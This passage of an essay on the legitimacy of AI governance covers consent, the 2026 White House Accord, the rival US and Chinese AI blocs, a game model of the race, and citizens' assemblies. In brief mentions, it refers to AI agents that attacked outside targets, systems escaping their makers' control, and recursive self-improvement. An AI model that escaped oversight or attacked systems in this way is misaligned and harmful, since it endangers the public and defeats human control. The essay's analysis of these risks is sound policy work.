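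An outsider could check for imposition by looking for three conditions:

- The person has no effective say. Even if enough people came to share her view, they would have no lawful route to a different decision.
- She has no affordable way to opt out. Refusing would cost her a livelihood, her safety or something else that nobody could reasonably expect her to give up.
- Nobody can reverse the result in practice, a state known as lock-in.

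The first condition refers to groups because one person's vote almost never changes the result of a national election. If an effective say meant being able to change the result alone, every democracy would be imposing all its laws on everyone.

| Decision | Effective say? | Affordable opt-out? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parliament raises income tax | Yes | No | Yes |
| A company redesigns its chatbot | No | Yes, by switching | Yes |
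| An employer makes staff use AI | Seldom, without a union | Only by changing jobs | Usually |
| A developer publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download | No | No | No |

Only the published model meets all three conditions. Taxpayers can't opt out, but they can elect a parliament that will cut the tax. The employees are in between, and how badly off they are depends on how easily they could find other work.

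These conditions don't depend on whether the outcome is good. A surgeon who cures an unconscious man against his known wishes has imposed the cure on him, even if he is grateful later. The Kenyan farmer has no vote on a race between the great powers, just as she had none on a treaty between them. She can't move out of reach of a system that escapes its makers' control, and she couldn't undo any damage it did, so a race could impose a future on her even if it turned out well.

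### Does using AI count as consent?

More than a billion people use AI, and most of them probably started by choice. Perhaps, by using it, they have tacitly consented to whatever future it leads to. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that anyone who enjoys a government's protection has tacitly consented to obey it, even a traveller who only uses its roads.

David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) with the case of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. Staying on board doesn't show that the man "freely consents to the dominion of the master", since he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Hume thought that a poor workman who knew no foreign language and lived on each day's wages had little more choice about leaving his country.

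Most chatbot users chose to use a chatbot, but that doesn't mean they agreed to the much larger changes that advanced AI may bring. In 1979, the philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. For example, if a chairman tells his board that he wants to move Thursday's meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have consented. They knew what he was asking, had time to answer, and could have objected easily and without serious consequences.

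A student who asks a chatbot to check her essay hasn't been asked whether the company should automate AI research. If she cancels her subscription, the company can't tell whether she objected to the pace of AI development or to the price. Like the passenger on Hume's ship, she has no practical way to leave, because cancelling wouldn't protect her from a cyberattack by AI agents or a fall in wages.

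People can contribute to an AI future without consenting to it. Users who know the risks and keep paying do help to fund the next model, and a defender of the companies could say that they have had plenty of warning. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a commuter who drives to work contributes to the traffic jam and may still vote for a congestion charge. Heavy AI users seem to be in a similar position, since most of those in Annenberg's summer survey said that government had done too little to regulate the technology.

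### When refusing costs too much

Competition can make people adopt AI even if all of them would rather nobody did. For example, ten freelance translators might share 100 jobs a week, ten each, and all prefer to work without AI. If one of them starts using it, doubles her output and takes 20 jobs, the other nine are left with 80, a little under nine each, so they have a reason to use it too. Once all ten use AI, they are back to ten jobs each, probably at a lower price.

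The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem among ice hockey players in 1973. Players went without helmets because wearing one put a player at a slight disadvantage, though many would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Workers sometimes get such a rule by bargaining together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. It helped that the contract covered all the major studios, so none could gain an edge by ignoring it.

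However, the translators' restraint would hurt their customers. An immigrant who can't afford a human translator for a letter from the tax office benefits from the competition that the translators want to stop. So the example shows that a translator can't afford to opt out, but not that most of the people affected would vote for restraint.

AI companies face the same pressure, and competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the race wouldn't stop even if the heads of the companies agreed to slow down, because the US and Chinese governments each fear that restraint would give the other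 an advantage.

### Is advanced AI inevitable?

If nobody could stop AI, it would be pointless to complain that the public was never asked about it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Karpf writes that nothing about the AI future is inevitable. In his view, new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation can change which uses are profitable.

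People who disagree about whether advanced AI is inevitable may be talking about different things. Somebody will quite likely build it eventually, since ideas spread, computing gets cheaper and several organisations are already close. It is much less plausible that AI has to arrive at the present pace. Amodei himself spent the autumn asking companies to slow down, which would be futile if the pace were fixed. Who will own the systems and what they will be for depend even more on choices people haven't made yet.

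In November, in the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". AI's benefits, and his belief that developers can build it safely, are reasons not to stop, but they don't show that stopping is infeasible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be made safe, so at least one company can stop.

The belief that nobody can slow AI down could also help make itself true, because a government that is sure its rivals will go ahead has little reason to propose a limit. In the January essay, Amodei made a similar point about the belief that AI will end in disaster, which he called false and self-fulfilling.

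### From the call to slow down to the Accord

Employees of AI companies spoke up before their bosses did. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026 with signatures from 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, asked the US government to develop ways of slowing AI if that became necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). By September, more than 1,300 had signed. Landemore and Tang describe it as a call for the US government to back an international slowdown.

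Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, and that it did not mean halting training or technical progress. Within hours Altman had agreed and promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, replied that "Dario is right."

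President Trump answered the next day at the Irish Open. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. It would help if the danger came mainly from China, but the argument is less convincing for loss of control, since the agents that attacked outside targets that summer belonged to an American company.

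Rivalry didn't prevent all cooperation. Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, and the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed these steps, but a hotline doesn't slow anyone's AI development.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu was more critical, summarising its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

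The administration also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. It is also supposed to prevent too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group had adopted its charter by mid-October.

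The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

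Dates are an improvement because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed one. But each company hires its own auditor. Landemore and Tang had already objected to that kind of arrangement in September, because evaluators hired by a company to judge it by its own risk thresholds can't reassure its rivals. Such evaluators are unlikely to reassure a sceptical public either.

### Is the government overriding a majority?

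On one reading of these events, an AI future is being imposed on people. In all five national polls that Hendrix compared, more than half of Americans either thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. Three of the best-known people in the industry also backed a slower pace, but the president refused. The public got a page of voluntary promises that Congress never voted on, and none of the commitments with dates limits how fast companies may improve their models. The administration chose this approach deliberately. When the Accord came out, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

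On the other reading, an elected government is doing its job. Trump won in 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and he revoked the order on his first day back in office. Polls are not votes, and people who answer them don't have to weigh a slower pace against a Chinese lead. In June, very few voters put AI among their main concerns. There are also polls in which most Americans want their country to lead the world in AI, and a president who followed every poll would have to follow those too.

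A forced slowdown would also impose a future on some people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Suppose a woman has three years to live, and researchers would find a cure in two years at the present pace or in four after a slowdown. She can't opt out of the slowdown, because the cure wouldn't exist in time, and her death would be irreversible. She at least has a vote if she is American, though patients like her would be heavily outnumbered, but she has no vote if she is Kenyan.

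How many people a slowdown would harm in this way depends on its design. Amodei's version would leave today's models in use and let progress continue. Even the indefinite pause that Hendrycks wants would exempt systems that predict protein structures, which might lead to some cures. Still, supporters of a slowdown can't claim that only their opponents are imposing a future on people.

The second reading is right that losing an argument with an elected government isn't imposition. But that defence depends on voters getting another chance while it still matters. Amodei estimates that a swarm of agents could be capable of catastrophic damage by September 2027, and Americans don't elect their next president until November 2028. If his estimate is roughly right, people who disagree with Trump will get their chance too late. If it is several years too early, they can vote for a president who will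 slow AI down, much as Swiss voters imposed a moratorium on GM crops against their government's wishes. So whether the administration is imposing a future on Americans depends partly on how accurate that estimate is.

The defence doesn't work for people abroad. They can't vote in American elections, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections even at home.

### Elections, state laws and town councils

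The midterm elections on 3 November 2026 gave American voters an earlier chance to respond, and Democrats campaigned against Trump's resistance to regulation. But a midterm vote is a clumsy way to set the pace of AI. The presidency wasn't on the ballot, and voters who cared about AI had to use the same vote to choose on inflation and immigration. Superville and Tang report that candidates of both parties were distancing themselves from data centres while Trump continued to support them. When both candidates in a race do this, voters have no real choice on the issue, although they have already influenced both candidates.

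Congress could still pass a law. In November Amodei proposed five principles for one: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people), and pacing of frontier AI development. The speed limits and pacing would meet the majority's main demand, which the Accord leaves out. The law would regulate the company that made the proposal, so legislators have reason to check it carefully, though most companies don't ask for speed limits on themselves.

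States have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers at these companies. Many of the leading companies are based in California, so a law passed there can affect what they do everywhere.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to override one.

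Supporters of an override reasonably argue that Californians shouldn't make AI policy for Texans, who had no vote in California. If Congress replaced the state laws with national rules, people would lose their say at the state level but gain one at the national level. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, people would lose their state-level say and get nothing in return. The Accord couldn't make up for that loss, because it is a voluntary promise that voters can't enforce.

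The most direct refusals have come from towns. Many communities have tried to block data centres because residents worry about farmland, water and electricity bills. In October 2025 the former senator Kyrsten Sinema urged officials in Chandler, Arizona, to approve one, arguing that federal rules would soon take the choice away from the city. Two months later the city council voted 7–0 to reject the project.

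A council like Chandler's can spare its residents the noise and the strain on the power grid by refusing a data center. If enough councils did the same, they could also make computing scarcer and more expensive, which would slow AI down a little without anyone having decided to slow it. But a single refusal mostly changes where the data center is built. The company can go to a town that needs the tax revenue more, and the models it trains there will still compete for jobs in Chandler.

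## Is the world splitting into rival AI blocs?

A national government that wants advanced AI has to get much of it from the United States or China, and both countries have begun to organise their suppliers and customers into groups. An AI bloc is a group of countries that share AI supplies, standards and rules and stand apart from a rival group. If the world (the society in question here) splits into two blocs, any general agreement on advanced AI will have to be between rivals.

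### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) names the other founders as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, Pax Silica had 25 signatories.

In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signers promise to try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack of technological advancements" in AI. In return, they are supposed to depend less on unreliable suppliers, act together against unfair trade, and help enforce one another's rules for protecting sensitive technology. The text doesn't mention China, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), pointed out that it isn't binding.

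A larger group of 35 countries signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* in June 2026. They support "pro-innovation regulation" and hope to export AI technology together. Neither document contains a common safety test or any limit on pace, so a country could honour both and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

Pax Silica has produced little so far. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it mainly as a signal to the rest of the world, since it added no new chip policies to the export controls and alliances that America already had. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is more sympathetic but found few tangible results. In March the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved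 or the department had spent.

On 15 November, ten members signed another declaration, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It covers ports, energy systems and digital platforms as well as chips, and proposes five working groups. But the signers still have no common list of restricted technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

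### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The 29 founders that signed on 16 July included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that nine more had joined by mid-August, bringing the total to 38.

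*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the founding agreement in November. The foreign ministry said China was taking the lead by ratifying, so most other members probably haven't ratified it yet. The ministry also promised practical cooperation and help for poorer countries in building their own AI skills and infrastructure. China also promotes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

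It is less clear what China wants from members in return. Stanciuc traces the thinking behind WAICO to a position paper that China took to the United Nations in July. In it, China asked countries to respect one another's "digital sovereignty", meaning each state's right to choose how it develops digital technology. This principle appeals to governments tired of conditions imposed by other countries, but it protects governments that use AI to watch or censor their citizens. It would also leave nobody with clear grounds for stopping a state whose choices endanger everyone else.

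### Can a country belong to both?

In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) quotes its main line: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Countries that also joined China's framework would lose their place in the American one. According to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the US hopes to deny China the resources it needs to build the most advanced AI.

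This is hard to reconcile with the State Department's statement at the launch that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", reported in The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Qi and Yin (2026) called the pressure a futile gamble in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But the State Department had not sent the letter by 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), and might still change the wording.

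Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* shows how much the country would lose by leaving either, especially the American one. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two flagship Kazakh-language models are built on models published by Meta. But it developed another national model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. Kazakhstan also has minerals that both sides want.

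The split is less clean than the two groups' barely overlapping memberships suggest. Even if every EU member counts as part of Pax Silica, more than half of the UN's 193 members had joined neither group by the autumn. The United States and China, which lead the two groups, also still sign documents together. On 24 July, eight days after the ceremony in Shanghai, they and the other members of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC issued a joint statement on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *APEC member economies issued statement on Promoting Development of Artificial Intelligence*.

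### Which parts of AI can split?

AI has several layers, and some are much easier to divide than others.

| Layer | What could divide it | What works against division |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences and customs checks | Smuggling, and new factories outside the controls |
| Models | Owners who refuse foreign customers | Published models, and copying from a model's answers |
| Data | Laws that keep personal or official data at home | Much of the text used in training is on the open web |
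| Standards | Separate tests and certificates | Exporters want to sell one product everywhere |
| Law | Different national rules, which already exist | Big markets can make foreign companies follow their rules |
| Values built into systems | Developers who train models to follow different rules | Users can retrain a published model |

García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that AI hardware can split between rival blocs but models mostly can't. Governments can count advanced chips and stop them at a border. But nobody can recall a published model file, so people in both blocs can run it. Developers can also train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. To the stronger model's owner, this may look like ordinary customers asking questions.

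Dividing the hardware still has some effect on models, because a model needs chips to run. A bloc short of chips could download an excellent model but run only a fraction of the copies its rival ran, which would matter a great deal if the work called for thousands of AI agents at once. Companies can also keep their best models to themselves, so even close allies of the United States can't take access for granted. At their June summit, the leaders of the G7 (seven large, rich democracies) discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, as techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported.

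So access to the newest systems could divide along with the chips, while older abilities spread to both sides.

The values built into a model can also spread from one bloc to the other. Chinese regulations from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects. But in 2025 the American company Perplexity took R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for download, and retrained it to discuss those subjects. Users can't do this to a model that runs only on its owner's servers. A country that imports AI therefore gets the supplier's values with it, unless it can download the model and has the skill to retrain it.

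### Europe and sovereign AI

Many governments want what they call sovereign AI, which they can run under their own laws, on equipment they control, and which no foreign government or company can switch off. The European Union wants this and has joined the American group anyway. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just adopted a package of measures for that purpose, including a second Chips Act to make Europe's semiconductor supply more secure.

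The two policies can conflict, since joining a US-led supply network may make Europe less dependent on China but more dependent on America. In November the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. 观察者网, which relayed its report, added that some member states thought the American rules were too broad and might restrict Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. Europe has leverage in ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, but García-Herrero thinks it is giving that leverage away.

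Canada, which Bean lists as a notable absence from Pax Silica, has looked for partners of a similar size. In February 2026 it signed a declaration with Germany on secure and sovereign AI, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Germany Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence*. In April it agreed to work with Finland on sovereign technology and high-performance computing, according to the tracker's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*.

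Almost no country can be fully independent in AI. Kazakhstan plans a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 processors, but it will have to import the processors. Sovereign AI can still give a country like Kazakhstan fairly good protection against sudden threats. If it runs a published model on its own computers, a foreign government can't cut it off overnight, as it could if the country rented access to a model abroad. The protection against slow pressure is poor, because the country would still fall behind over the following years as its chips aged and better models appeared elsewhere.

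### The race as a game

Whether rival blocs could slow down together depends on what each side expects to gain by racing alone. Game theorists often study this kind of problem with the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave to catch a hare, which is worth less but takes only one hunter.

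Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to slow AI development or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the result is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **The United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing alone scores 3 here, less than slowing together, because the country that races gains a lead but runs a higher risk of losing control of its own systems. The United States does best by matching China's choice, whether that is to slow or to race. Once both countries are slowing, or both are racing, neither has a reason to change course alone.

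The American choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that China will slow. Slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two thirds. At 60%, slowing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so a government that thinks its rival will *probably* slow down should still race. At 70%, slowing is the better choice, worth 2.8 against 2.7 for racing.

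In this game both countries already want the same outcome, so they only need assurance. Inspections, chip tracking and a hotline could each help by raising *p*.

If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, because whoever gets ahead can dominate the other, then racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. That is more than 4*p* for every possible probability, so racing is always the better choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both slowed. Assurance alone doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will slow gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing.

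Some kind of compulsion is then necessary. If racing carried a penalty of more than 1, the game would become a stag hunt again. With a penalty of more than 2, slowing would be better whatever the other side did. But no authority can impose such a penalty on the United States and China, so they would have to impose it on each other, for example by withholding chips or minerals.

They could also threaten to start racing again. Suppose they choose once a year whether to race, and each will race from then on if it catches the other cheating. A cheat gains 1 in the first year (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later year (2 instead of 4). Cheating brings no net gain as long as, after each year, the contest has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing for another. Inspectors are therefore useful in the prisoner's dilemma too, since a country can't respond to cheating it hasn't noticed. But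 the threat fails if a single year's lead could settle the contest for good.

So people who disagree about assurance and compulsion may really be disagreeing about whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a number above 4. Someone who thinks a hastily built superintelligence would probably turn on its makers should choose 3 or less. Amodei's September plan, which starts with the democracies, falls somewhere in between.

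One country with the higher number is enough to start a race. If the United States values racing alone at 5 and China values it at 3, the United States will race whatever China does. China will then race as well, because racing is worth 2 to it and holding back is worth 0. A race can also start by mistake, if China wrongly believes that the American number is 5. Politicians who talk about winning may be addressing voters at home, but rival governments hear them too and may form that mistaken belief.

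The blocs could raise or lower these numbers. If Pax Silica did deprive China of resources, a lone American lead would be larger and last longer, making racing more attractive to the United States. But chip controls are also one of the few penalties strong enough to matter. The United States could offer to relax them in return for verified limits, though the *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no such offer.

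The model leaves out a lot. For example, real governments can slow down a little, and they don't fully control their companies. The model is mainly useful for showing which belief an argument depends on.

### Is a divided world better or worse?

There are reasonable arguments for division. A single global authority over AI could impose one set of values on everybody, and people might have no way to remove it. With two suppliers, a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can turn to the other, as Kazakhstan has done. Having two systems of rules also allows some comparison, so if one bloc licensed AI doctors and the other banned them, each could learn from the other's results.

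This argument works better for a world with many centres of power than for one with two. Countries in the present groups aren't closely matched by values. Brazil, a democracy, helped found WAICO with Belarus and Cuba, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, signed the San Francisco Declaration. A Brazilian who wants AI to reflect democratic values gains nothing obvious from the split. One country in each group also supplies a large share of the technology, and the split limits that country's power over the rival group's members more than its power over its own partners. Rivals also have reasons to hide their failures, which makes the comparison unreliable.

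The case against division is strongest where one side's mistake could hurt both. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory in one bloc could attack computers in the other, whatever the rules there. If the American bloc required a safety test that delayed new models by six months, its companies could complain that Chinese companies faced no such delay, and Chinese companies could make the same complaint if China required a test. Each government would then have a reason to weaken its rules.

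Small countries would face a different problem. If the United States sends its letter and follows through, Kazakhstan will have to give up either its place in Pax Silica or its seat in WAICO. Small countries can play one supplier off against another, a supposed advantage of division, only while both suppliers tolerate it.

Rival blocs can still agree on some things. In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union led hostile alliances, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Blocs might make talks simpler, since a deal between the two leading countries could bring in many of their partners. The treaty on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues drafted starts with the United States and China for much the same reason. So a split needn't rule out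 common limits on the most dangerous projects, but each side would have to be able to check that the other was complying, and cutting trade and scientific contact makes that harder.

### What has the United Nations done?

The UN is the obvious forum for countries outside both blocs, as well as for those in them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The job of the panel's 40 experts is to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year, without recommending particular policies. The dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI.

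The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, but China and many American allies voted in favour, so the vote didn't split along bloc lines. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July, less than two weeks before the WAICO ceremony. Business groups used the occasion to ask for policies that would speed up AI adoption, as ICC's *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) records. That request is reasonable for countries with little access to AI, but it doesn't address whether to slow frontier development.

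Neither body can make binding rules, inspect a laboratory or punish a country that races. Their members are experts and officials, while the proposed world assembly would include ordinary people. The panel could still affect the race by changing what governments believe. If its reports convinced both Washington and Beijing that a country racing alone would seriously endanger itself, each might value a lone lead at 3 instead of 5, and inspections might then be enough. The panel would find it harder to convince a government that voted against its appointment.

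## Do citizens' assemblies bring agreement?

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. It would give ordinary people a seat, which neither of the UN's new bodies on AI does. Nearly all the evidence on whether assemblies produce agreement comes from single countries, and some of the best evidence about agreement on AI comes from one American county.

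### How an assembly works

In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked a group of residents whether and how its government should use AI. Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the assembly, mailed 15,000 letters to people on the voter and tax rolls. According to Barrett and Greene, it also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It then picked 40 people from those who replied, who roughly matched the county's population on characteristics such as age, gender and race.

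Fewer than 40 people seem to have taken part in Snohomish County's assembly. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40, probably the number selected. Each participant received $500, and the organisers provided childcare, because council meetings tend to attract retired homeowners with time to spare. A lottery can't completely remove this bias, because anyone who threw away the invitation letter had no chance of selection, and organisers can match participants to the county's population more easily by age than by interest in AI.

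The members worked for roughly 40 hours over three weekends, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. They questioned professors and AI company leaders, and small groups reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used. They also acted out scenes, including one where a caller having a heart attack tries to get help from an obtuse AI operator. Then they drafted proposals and posted them on the walls for others to comment on. On the last day they voted anonymously by phone. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 passed.

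A deliberative poll, like the ones on electricity in Texas, uses similar discussions but doesn't ask participants to write anything together. Ideally, researchers also question a control group that didn't take part, which makes a poll better at showing whether discussion changed anyone's mind. An assembly does more to encourage compromise, since members who need 80% support for a proposal have to reword it until some opponents can back it.

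### Abortion in Ireland

The best-known test of an assembly on a moral question is Ireland's. Since 1983 the Irish constitution had given the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and politicians were reluctant to reopen the question of abortion. In 2016 the government set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, Mary Laffoy. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision.

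In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted opposed keeping the constitutional provision unchanged, and 64% wanted abortion to be lawful without any restriction as to reason. Of that 64%, 48% chose a time limit of 12 weeks and 44% chose 22. So the assembly agreed that the law had to change, but about a third of the voting members rejected its central recommendation. Few of those members can have adopted the majority's view of how much protection an embryo deserves.

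On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the provision, very close to the assembly's 64%, though the questions differed. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote, so the assembly probably didn't persuade many of them. It seems instead to have shown politicians that a majority already existed or was within reach. Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, is sceptical of assemblies in general but accepts that Ireland's helped politicians overcome inertia on abortion and same-sex marriage.

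In March 2024, however, Irish voters rejected two changes that grew out of an assembly on gender equality. The change to the definition of the family was rejected by 67.7% of voters, and the change on care by 73.9%. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, which may have reduced support for that change, but the assembly members' strong agreement clearly hadn't spread to the country.

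### Do groups move together or apart?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that discussion can make people more extreme. In 2005 he and two colleagues gathered about 60 Coloradans in ten small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. After talking, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and the members of each group disagreed less with one another. People in a like-minded group hear many new arguments for the view they already hold and few against it, and they may also want to fit in.

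America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Texas in September 2019, brought members of different parties together and got the opposite result. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five subjects, including immigration and health care, while 844 others served as a control group. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. On many of the most divisive proposals the parties ended up closer together, and their members felt warmer towards each other.

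These results are consistent with each other, since the Texas groups had trained moderators, balanced briefings and members from both parties. How long the effect lasts is less clear. A year later, the participants still voted differently from the control group. The researchers attributed this to greater political engagement, but people can stay engaged in politics after they have gone back to disagreeing. NORC's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* reports that support for online voter registration rose from 45% to 65% at a later national event, held in 2023 on election rules. Total support could rise without the parties moving closer, so this is weaker evidence about division than the 2019 figures.

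A randomly selected assembly on AI may not have enough disagreement. Most Americans already think that AI is moving too fast, so a representative American assembly on the pace of AI would start with a lopsided majority, and Sunstein's experiment suggests that majority could grow during deliberation. Secret ballots like Snohomish's reduce the pressure to conform, but they don't supply missing arguments. The organisers would have to make sure that someone, such as a patient waiting for a cure, put the minority's case well.

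### What did people agree on about AI?

Members of the Snohomish assembly arrived with very different hopes. Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, told KNKX she was "very against AI". Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, used it every day and hoped it could make the county more efficient. They and the other members agreed that staff should disclose when AI has helped to answer a resident's email, that humans should always make the final decisions, and that an oversight board should classify the county's systems by risk. They could agree on these measures and ground rules without having to say whether a future full of AI would be a good one.

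Members agreed less when a proposal had an obvious drawback. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, got 79% of the vote. If all 29 people voted, that is 23 votes, one short of the number required. Rhodes herself pointed out that the county couldn't easily pay for an AI system and also keep every employee whose work it did. Members all accepted that the county should stop using a system that was wrong too often, but some proposed a maximum error rate of 15% and others one closer to 5%.

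The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer would call that last point a kind of meta-consensus. In a 2006 article they distinguished three forms:

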